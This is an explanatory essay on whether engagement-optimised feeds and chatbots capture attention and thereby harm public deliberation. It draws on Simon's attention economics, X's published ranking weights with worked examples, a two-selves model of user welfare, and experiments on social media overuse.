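# Attention capture by engagement-optimised systems as a harm to collective deliberation

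## Attention, engagement and deliberation: the terms and the argument

Attention capture means holding a person's attention by means that bypass or override what that person would choose to attend to on reflection. The term is used in the debate about social media feeds, video apps and, lately, chatbots. The makers of these products earn more when people keep watching, clicking or chatting, and often tune their software to keep them doing so. Much of the debate is about harm to individuals, such as lost sleep, lost evenings and children who cannot put the phone down. Another complaint is that attention capture harms the public as a whole, because people who share a government have common problems to talk through and cannot do it properly while these products hold their attention. This argument draws on an old idea about information, a business model and an account of how a public reaches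 decisions.

### Attention as a scarce resource

In a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information, Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits eat up a supply of lettuce. Simon concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people have to attend to some things at the expense of others. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long extracts from the essay.

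It follows that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions. It also follows that more information can be the wrong remedy. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) picks out Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind at busy times. The ministry installed much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether officials could read the extra output. Simon instead wanted filters that would reduce the time a manager spent taking in information. A modern feed is also a very powerful filter, but a company that sells advertising has a reason to want readers to stay longer.

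Economists have since made the idea more exact. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, define attention as the selective allocation of "a scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks to the exclusion of others. "Rivalrous" means that attention used for one task is unavailable for another. Their review describes a 1957 laboratory experiment in which listeners who heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, could follow only one, but had little trouble following a single passage at double speed. At least in hearing, attention seems to be limited more by the number of separate streams than by the number of words.

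Loewenstein and Wojtowicz also distinguish several influences on attention. Some are automatic, as when a loud noise turns a head. Others come from a person's goals, memories and beliefs, or from feelings such as boredom and curiosity, which make one object of attention more appealing than another. Most of this steering happens without any decision, but the definition requires that the person *could* take control. Attentional agency is this ability to direct attention deliberately and for reasons. The idea of capture assumes both that people can choose what to attend to and that something else can override their choice.

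Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel as Simon, thought of attention as a process that takes longer than a glance. In Caulfield's summary, attending to something in Deutsch's sense means noticing it, keeping track of it, working out what it resembles, deciding how to respond, responding, and learning from the result. Someone who watches something for twenty seconds may complete only the first two steps.

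### How firms earn money from attention

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz estimate that the average person spends about six and a half hours a day on the internet. Firms compete for those hours because they can sell them, a trade usually called the "attention economy". In its most common form, a company attracts people with a free service, and advertisers pay to appear in front of them.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 98 percent (Meta, 2026). Susan Li, the company's finance chief, told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that two things drive revenue: delivering engaging experiences and "monetizing that engagement over time".

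Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. In the second quarter of 2026, the number rose 14 percent on the year before and the price rose 12 percent, which together imply growth of about 28 percent, close to the 27 percent Meta reported. Over roughly the same period, the number of people using its apps each day rose only 3 percent, to 3.60 billion, so the growth in ads came mostly from showing each person more of them. A company can do that by keeping people on its apps for longer or by showing more ads per hour, and these totals do not separate the two. But on the 2025 call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited better recommendations with a 5 percent rise in time spent on Facebook in a single quarter and a 10 percent rise on Threads, its text-based app.

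*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that longer use also produces more data about the user. These data improve ad targeting, which gives the company another reason to prolong use.

A subscription firm charges the same fee whether a subscriber watches for one hour a month or sixty, so extra viewing brings in no direct revenue. But people who stop using a service are likely to cancel it, so subscription firms also compete for attention.

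Firms that depend on advertising also want to keep their users over the long term, so the contrast with advertising is less sharp than it looks. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platforms would give up a substantial number of daily users now if they could be confident of having more later, and that teams chase short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and member of the *Better Feeds* group, similarly argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that companies rank by engagement because it is good at keeping users over the long term.

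### The terms, and one example

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Recommender systems produce the feeds on Facebook and TikTok, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* places Netflix's film suggestions and Amazon's product suggestions in the same class. A typical system sorts items by a ranking score, a number based largely on predictions of what the user will do with each item.

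A generative model produces new text, images, sound or video using patterns in its training data, whereas a recommender system picks from existing items. A chatbot is a generative model that people use through conversation. Generative models and recommender systems increasingly work together. Zuckerberg told investors on the 2025 call that Meta's feeds had first carried posts from friends, then added posts from professional creators, and would now add a large body of AI-made content, all of which the recommender systems would have to sort.

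Engagement is measured behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, messages sent and return visits. A log of engagement doesn't show whether people were glad afterwards of what they did. Moehring and colleagues note that people comment on things they dislike as well as things they like, so a platform can learn little from a comment alone. They also place behaviour on a scale from impulsive, such as resharing a link without opening it, to deliberative, such as filling in a survey. Engagement optimisation is choosing or generating content to raise predicted engagement.

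Collective deliberation is the process by which a public raises common questions, exchanges reasons about them and forms opinions that can guide decisions.

Suppose a town council proposes to close the high street to cars. A resident opens a video app, and its recommender system picks from millions of clips and first shows her twenty seconds of shouting from a three-hour council meeting. She watches it twice and types an angry reply. The app logs both as engagement and uses them to help choose what to show her next. She then asks the app's chatbot what the plan involves, and the generative model behind it writes a four-sentence summary. That weekend she argues about deliveries with a shopkeeper who has seen a different clip. The local paper prints letters on both sides, and in the spring the council votes with some idea of what the town thinks. The arguing, the letters and the opinion that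 forms from them are collective deliberation.

The clip is a small-town version of an example in *The Attention Economy and the Collapse of Cognitive Autonomy*, a student essay by Masoud (2025), in which millions of people see one 20-second outburst from a congressional hearing that lasted hours. Masoud presents this as harmful. The town's clip could have harmed deliberation or helped it, since without the clip the resident might never have heard of the plan.

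The argument about attention capture concerns the loose deliberation of a whole public, which goes on in kitchens, newspapers, party meetings and comment threads. Most people drift in and out of it, and it competes for their time with everything else on their phones. It has no chair or timetable, unlike a citizens' assembly, whose organisers draw a group of residents by lot, arrange briefings from experts and advocates, seat the members at small tables with facilitators and ask for recommendations at the end. The assembly's timetable determines what everyone attends to and for how long.

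### The argument in five steps

Popular versions of the argument make several claims at once. *Pay Attention* (Michel and Gandon, 2024) draws on more than 70 papers and books to argue that the techniques platforms use to catch attention polarise opinion, spread falsehoods and endanger democracy, and it recommends regulating what it calls the attention market. It uses "capture" broadly, for more or less any success in that market, whereas the definition used here requires that something bypass or override reflective choice. Masoud argues that people's weakened control over their own focus, added up across millions of users, weakens democratic institutions. These arguments contain five claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

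1. *Widely used systems select or generate content by predicted engagement.* Engagement need not be the only thing they count, so long as it does much of the work. The claim would be false if the largest feeds and chatbots turned out to run mainly on something else, such as users' stated preferences or editors' judgements of quality.

2. *Engagement comes apart from what people would choose on reflection, so these systems capture attention.* A model that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises gives the flavour: each user has an impulsive self, which often does the consuming, and a reflective self, which holds the long-term values, and some content is junk food while some is salad. Evidence that people who thought it over would pick much the same content, for much the same hours, would refute this.

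3. *Collective deliberation depends on attention.* The attention in question is that of ordinary members of the public, given to common questions and to one another's reasons. The claim fails if publics form equally well-reasoned opinions when most people pay almost no attention, perhaps because journalists, parties and a small interested minority do the work for everybody else.

4. *Losing that attention would be a harm of its own kind.* Critics of digital technology already have two well-developed complaints, about abstraction (treating people through a simplified representation that leaves out what matters) and extraction (taking their data, labour or other value without fair consent or return). If one or both of those complaints fully described every case of lost attention, with nothing left over, there would be no separate harm to name.

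5. *The loss is in fact occurring.* This is a claim about the present: engagement-optimised systems are now taking attention that public deliberation would otherwise have had. It would be refuted by good comparisons showing that people give common questions as much attention, and share as many of them, with these systems as they would without them.

Some of the claims could be true even if others are false. People might be paying less attention to public affairs because they prefer football to the council, and would still prefer it after thinking it over. Democracy might then be worse off, but nobody's attention would have been captured. If the lost attention did turn out to be a case of extraction, the damage would be just as real, and it would be an open question whether remedies designed for extraction could address it.

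The largest gap in the argument is between effects on individuals and effects on the public. A person can lose an hour a night to a feed and regret it without taking anything from public deliberation, if they would otherwise have spent the hour watching a television drama. Evidence that individuals' attention is captured is therefore not evidence that the public has lost anything, so the fifth claim needs separate evidence.

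## How feeds rank content by predicted engagement

The argument first claims that widely used systems select or generate content by predicted engagement. This is easiest to check for feeds, because X (formerly Twitter) has published large parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023. The numbers in that code are specific to X, but after the first release the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that X was running the same standard kind of engagement-prediction system as most major platforms.

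### Finding candidates and predicting what people will do

A feed cannot score every post each time someone opens the app, so it first cuts millions of posts to a shortlist. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the shortlist for X's For You feed held roughly 1,500 posts in 2023, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,700 for the 2025 version of the code.

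A feed can look up posts from accounts the user follows, but it needs a model to find good candidates among strangers' posts. In the version that X (2026) released in May, one neural network turns the user's details and past activity into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. A resident who has watched three clips about parking will therefore get more clips about parking, even if she follows nobody who posts them. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted.

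A larger model next predicts what she would do with each remaining post. In 2023 this model was a neural network with several thousand inputs describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement. X has since replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted from its language model, Grok. X's engineers say they removed all the hand-designed inputs, so the model works from what the user has liked, replied to and shared before. For every post, it produces a separate probability for each of many actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, watching the video and following the author. It also predicts unwelcome actions, such as muting, blocking and reporting. The model predicts what users will do, which is different from whether they endorse what they are shown.

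### Turning predictions into a score

The system now needs one ranking score for each post. X gives every action a weight, multiplies the weight by the predicted probability of the action, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. In 2023, Twitter's scoring gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Li and Gao also use 13.5 for replies, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early account from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply the same weight as 27 reposts. The mismatch is probably because X changed the file that held the weights soon after releasing the code, a change the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions.

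Suppose two posts about the plan to close the high street reach the same resident's shortlist. One is an explainer with a map of the new delivery bays, and the other is a provocation that calls anyone who drives to the shops a parasite. The model gives the explainer a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.02 of a repost and 0.01 of a reply, and gives the provocation 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06 respectively. These probabilities are invented.

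Explainer: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.205

Provocation: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.06 = 0.85

The provocation ranks first with about four times the explainer's score, although the resident is less than half as likely to like it. Replies account for 0.81 of its score of 0.85. It would still rank first with any reply weight above 0.6, far below the 13.5 used here, because its chance of a reply is 0.05 higher, while the explainer gains 0.03 more from likes.

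Negative feedback can reverse the order. The full 2023 list, which the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces, includes weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. If the provocation has a 1 percent chance of negative feedback and the explainer has none, the provocation's score falls to 0.11. A formula like this one favours provocations only if people are much more likely to reply to them than to complain about them.

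X published a new set of live weights on 13 August 2026, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
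| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights, the explainer scores 0.12 and the provocation 0.34, so the provocation still ranks first. The weight for copied links could reverse that order. If the resident had a 1.2 percent chance of copying the explainer's link to send to a neighbour, and no chance of doing so with the provocation, the explainer would score 0.36 and rank first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which actions a company counts.

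Each weight in the table multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Soon after the August release, people divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day. A report is also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on these figures predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

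Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and simulated it on posts from the 2024 US election. Switching to the August 2026 weights barely changed the order of the posts (the rank correlation was 0.995, where 1 means the same order). Li and Gao think adding the predictions together matters more than the weights, because a post can make up for few expected replies with many expected likes. They class likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful responses. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46.4 percent for those linking to reliable sites.

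The proposed remedy is to scale down the score of any post that seems unlikely to draw enough replies and quotes. In the simulation, a fairly strict setting cut the unreliable posts' share of exposure by about 8 percent. This might help against false news, but it would worsen the ranking in the high street example, where the provocation is six times as likely as the explainer to draw a reply. Replying takes more effort than liking a post, but many people will make that effort to insult a stranger.

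### Adjustments and limits

After computing the weighted sum, X adjusts the ranking in several further steps, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned and AI-assisted reading of X's August code. To stop one account from filling the feed, X reduces the scores of an author's later posts: the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third 43.75 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If the provocation came from such an account, its August score would drop from 0.34 to about 0.26, still twice the explainer's. Another step keeps very similar posts apart, giving up some score for variety. X also sometimes lifts a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives a little-seen post a chance to find readers.

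In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (July 2026) reported a change meant to help people see more from profiles they follow. By August, a reply to an original post had a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the user and the poster followed each other. This adjustment still favours engagement, because a friend's post gains a lot from it if the model predicts that the user will reply, and very little otherwise.

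A separate system enforces safety rules by checking posts for labels such as spam, malicious links, hateful content and graphic violence, and deciding whether each post may appear at all. X will show some labelled posts to the author's followers but keep them out of other users' feeds. Narayanan has criticised this kind of demotion because the author may never learn of it.

Users can also give feedback directly. On Facebook, tapping "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X's code reserves position 12 in the feed for a survey. Surveys can capture opinions that clicks don't reveal, but a company will have far more clicks than survey responses.

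Firms also change weights when they dislike the results. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had for a time counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook later cut the angry face's weight to zero, after its data scientists found that posts drawing that reaction were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic material.

Advertisers and the law also influence what feeds show. X's ad system can rearrange posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones, and the August code contains a filter written for Brazil's election rules. Engagement is therefore rarely the only objective. But most of these rules on X remove or reorder posts in a list already ranked by predicted engagement. They occasionally raise a post by a small author, but otherwise do little to help posts with low predicted engagement.

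### Logging, retraining and testing

The app logs what the user does with the feed, and the company trains later versions of the model on those logs. Narayanan argues that the data matter much more than the code. Two models with different algorithms and the same training data will usually behave more alike than two models with the same algorithm and different data.

The logs come from people using a feed that an earlier model arranged, so past rankings influence later ones. When the resident types an angry reply to the council clip, the model raises its estimate that she will reply to similar clips. Her next feed contains more of them, which gives her more occasions to reply. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* covers a study in which replies made up only 6.8 percent of participants' interactions on X but had an outsized effect on what the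 feed showed them afterwards. The explanation of the mechanism is tentative, but it is consistent with a formula that gives replies ten times the weight of likes.

Because of this loop, nobody can calculate a post's reach from its score. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people, since every additional view can lead to engagement that changes later predictions. Only X could have run the experiment needed to measure the true effect.

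That experiment is an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. For example, to decide whether to lower the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, X could give the lower weight to a random 1 percent of users for two weeks and compare them with everyone else on time spent, return visits and reports. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the weight. Bekavac and Mayer found that X sets many live values outside the code, and that these can differ between experimental groups.

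Engagement also affects the feed through A/B tests. If a company keeps whichever version holds people longest, it is optimising the feed for time spent, even if time spent appears nowhere in the ranking formula. The published weights don't show whether a company does this, because they don't include the criteria it used to choose between versions.

### What the platforms have disclosed

Facebook's best-known weights date from January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how close the two people were. Without that adjustment, and counting each reply as a significant comment, the explainer would score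 0.50 and the provocation 1.94. The ratio is close to the one from X's 2023 weights, although the two companies chose their weights separately.

In December 2021, the New York Times described a leaked document that explained TikTok's ranking formula to the company's non-technical staff. In simplified form, the formula multiplied the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the expected playing time and the probability that the user plays the video by a value assigned to each, then added the four products. According to the document, TikTok wanted users to come back and to spend more time on the app.

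Playing time differs from the other terms because the user doesn't have to do anything except keep watching. X's 2023 formula seemed to leave out how long someone would pause over a post. Narayanan approved of the omission because he thought rewarding such pauses would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By August 2026 X had added a weight of 0.004 for each second a user was predicted to spend on a post. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8 percent chance of a like. The first prediction Meta lists in its account of the Facebook feed is how long the user will spend looking at a post.

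Meta has continued to attribute longer use to better predictions, as it did for Facebook and Threads in 2025. In July 2026 the company linked improvements in its AI to more time spent on Instagram. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* that the app's newest systems had become better at predicting what people would watch next. Earlier that year, on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was working on merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Bekavac and Mayer quote his statement as a sign that other companies are following X.

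Meta made these statements to investors, who welcome news that people are staying longer. But the company is well placed to know, because it can run A/B tests that separate the effect of a new model from that of an event such as a World Cup. As a listed company, it also has good reason to be accurate with investors.

The evidence on X is better, though it has gaps. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed through the 2025 code, about 615,000 lines, to find where each decision originated. They could trace no further at 13 points, where code that runs on the live service depends on a model, list or setting that X hadn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release included live weights, which filled one important gap, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

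There is little doubt that the biggest feeds rank content by predicted engagement. X has published a formula that scores posts this way. The formulas we have for Facebook and TikTok come from older leaks, but Meta still describes its feed as a system that selects what people are most likely to engage with.

### How creators adapt

Ranking by predicted engagement also affects what people write. They can see which posts do well, and many of them depend on the result for income, status or votes. They don't need to know the ranking formula. A campaign manager who notices that attacks get ten times as many comments as policy papers will write more attacks.

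Published weights make it easier to tailor posts to the ranking system. Two weeks after X's August release, the music-industry site Hypebot published a guide to what the code meant for musicians and marketers. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) covers video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. The 2023 weights had already given authors a strong reason to start reply loops, because a reply that the author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times that of a like.

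Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use the term "engagement-bait" for content made to generate engagement, which is often misleading or sensational. They argue that it can crowd out honest attempts to talk across political divides. They offer anecdotal evidence that people who write politicians' online messages report needing inflammatory language to compete. Documents in the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting included a more specific case, in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's 2018 change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. The figure is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to go negative, but the team was describing its own decisions.

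This kind of adaptation is hard to detect in an A/B test. If X raised the weight of a reply for 1 percent of users, hardly any authors would notice, and those who did would still write the same posts for everyone. The test and control groups would then see posts drawn from the same supply. If X raised the weight for all users, authors would have a reason to change what they write, and the supply would change. A company could therefore find in a careful test that a new weight does little harm, then get a different result when it applies the weight to everyone.

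In November 2026, X responded to posts that push people to reply, share or click by adding labels for them, and by about the start of December it was checking those labels when it built the feed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code, Mick quotes X's description of the reply label, under which a post gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live because one switch is missing from the public code. Over the same months, X made the weight for "not interested" more negative on at least four occasions, from −43.2 to −55.72, and raised the weight of a like to 0.708.

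This kind of label works for posts with lines like "Agree or disagree? Tell me below". The provocation about drivers would be harder to catch because it contains no request for replies.

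## When holding attention becomes capture

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement tends to hold people's attention, but so does a good teacher. The argument's second claim is that these systems also capture attention, because what engages people differs from what they would choose on reflection. Testing that claim requires a definition of capture precise enough to determine whether a given hour on an app counts.

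### What counts as capture

Capture bypasses or overrides what a person would choose on reflection. An hour on an app therefore counts as capture only if she would, on reflection, have chosen to spend it differently, and the app's means of holding her attention explain why she didn't. For example, the next video may have started automatically, so she never decided whether to keep watching, or she may have decided to stop but kept watching.

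Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, distinguish revealed from considered preferences, which helps to define "on reflection". People show revealed preferences when they choose among the options they happen to notice. Their considered preferences are the choices they would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. A reflective choice follows considered preferences. Because those conditions rarely hold, all the evidence about reflective choices is indirect.

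Interest also holds attention, but someone absorbed in a documentary about whales would, on reflection, make the same choice again. Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants, whereas a feed can capture someone's attention for a whole evening without changing their opinions. Distraction draws attention away from something but need not hold it afterwards, as when a text message breaks a train of thought in two seconds.

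Manipulation is harder to separate from capture. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. X's ranking formula, for example, has no intentions. Capture doesn't require any, so a firm that wanted to please its users could still capture their attention by accident.

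*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems mean that people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. Capture involves something like the self-control problem, but it can happen on a first visit, before any habit has formed.

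In interface research, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) uses a related term, "attention capture dark patterns", for designs that manipulate users into spending time and attention on an app against their best interests. This differs from the standard of reflective choice, which is the user's own, because an outsider can also have a view about someone's best interests.

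### Five test cases

A reader plans to read one chapter of a thriller, but cliffhangers at the end of every chapter keep them up until two in the morning. If, on reflection, they would rather have slept, the last few hours were capture, even with a book. Most people who stay up with a novel seem glad they did, though, and in that case the book simply interested them.

An automatic response is not enough for capture. A fire alarm seizes attention faster than any feed and leaves no time for a decision, but a working alarm doesn't capture attention, because almost everyone would choose, on reflection, to have it do that. A faulty alarm that rang all night would capture attention, because almost no one would choose that.

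Whether a slot machine just holds attention or captures it depends on the player. A woman who takes $40 to a casino, plays for an hour and goes home when the money runs out has spent the evening as she meant to. The machine captures the attention of her brother, who sets himself the same limit but loses his wages because the next spin always begins before he has acted on that limit.

Suppose a man spends three hours a day on a video app and endorses all of that time. If he knows the total, has thought about what else he might do and would still choose the app, there is no capture, even if the app ranks videos purely by predicted watch time and his family disapproves. His endorsement counts for less if he believes he spends only forty minutes a day. A harder doubt is that years of use may have shaped the tastes by which he judges the app. But years of listening to opera can also shape a person's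 taste for it, so this effect alone doesn't show capture.

His neighbour spends two hours a night on the same app and regrets one of them. She may regret twenty minutes because the clips happened to be dull, and another ten because she was avoiding a tax form, which she would have done without the app. For the remaining half-hour she wanted to go to bed but kept watching because one clip ran into the next, and only that half-hour is capture. Regret is therefore a rough guide. It overstates capture here, but it can also understate it, since people don't always notice that they would have chosen differently.

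### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built the model of junk food and salad that illustrated the second claim. They assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only how long users stay. Any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

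The impulsive self, called system 1, reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user actually wants. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities govern what happens:

- *v̄*, the value, is the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
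- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- *W*, the outside option, is what the user could gain by doing something else for the length of one item.

Once system 2 has had enough, further items bring it no benefit, but the user can leave only when system 1 loses interest. A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs W, because the user gives up something else and gets nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives:

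session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare formula comes out negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to the user while interest lasts, the outside option is worth 1, and the span is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average. Now suppose the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

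| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time on the platform doubles while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits, which they call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

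Suppose instead the platform keeps moreishness at zero and finds content that stays interesting for longer, which raises the span to about 0.929. Sessions again average 14 items, but welfare is 14 instead of 6. Both changes would score the same in an A/B test that measured only session length.

Moreishness can raise welfare if more moreish items are also more enjoyable. If their value rises from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, welfare reaches nearly 15 at sessions of about 12 items. A platform that kept pushing for longer sessions would extend them to nearly 30 items, and welfare would fall back to zero.

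Engagement can also mislead when the content isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This is a borderline case of capture because the viewer would have chosen the short video if she had known of it, but she is free to leave and wants to continue at every step.

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but contains no data on how often they do. It also assumes that system 2 foresees how long system 1 will keep the user on the app, and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. Users in the model can therefore overuse a platform, but they can't be worse off on average for using it. Real people may misjudge whether a visit is worth it, or have some other reason to visit.

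### Evidence that people would choose differently

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

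Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). But they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the feed that held people longer also showed them political tweets they wanted less.

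Those political tweets were angrier than the ones in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. They also contained more hostility between political sides (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17).

Milli and colleagues next re-ranked each user's pool of about twenty tweets, putting first the ones the user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So a feed that avoids capturing users' attention could still be a poor place to hear the other side's reasons.

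A quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" involves little reflection, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one by one, so their ratings are weak evidence of how long they would have wanted to spend reading them.

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment on time spent on apps, using evidence of what people did as well as what they said. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that logged their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app on their phones. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it. People therefore chose their limits a day before facing the temptation, which makes their choices a reasonable stand-in for reflective ones.

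Participants had no financial incentive to set limits, but 78 percent set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits, which suggests they expected to overdo it without them.

Another randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, as habit formation predicts.

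Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day. The experiment itself supports 22 of those minutes. The other 26 come from how habits amplify overuse in the model, and depend on the model's assumptions.

Participants also varied widely around the average. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, but they also cite estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, most people fall roughly in the table's third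 row, where sessions run longer than people want but still benefit them.

The experiment is good evidence of a gap between what people do and what they would choose, but much weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers did not vary the ranking or design of any app. The six apps included web browsers, which have no feed, so some of the 48 minutes would presumably remain even if every feed were chronological. The size of the gap today is also uncertain. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, the researchers guided them through setting their limits, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

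People may also stay on a platform for reasons unrelated to impulse. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much money they would want to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how much users would want if the other participating students at their university were also being asked to leave, and the averages fell to $39 and $37.

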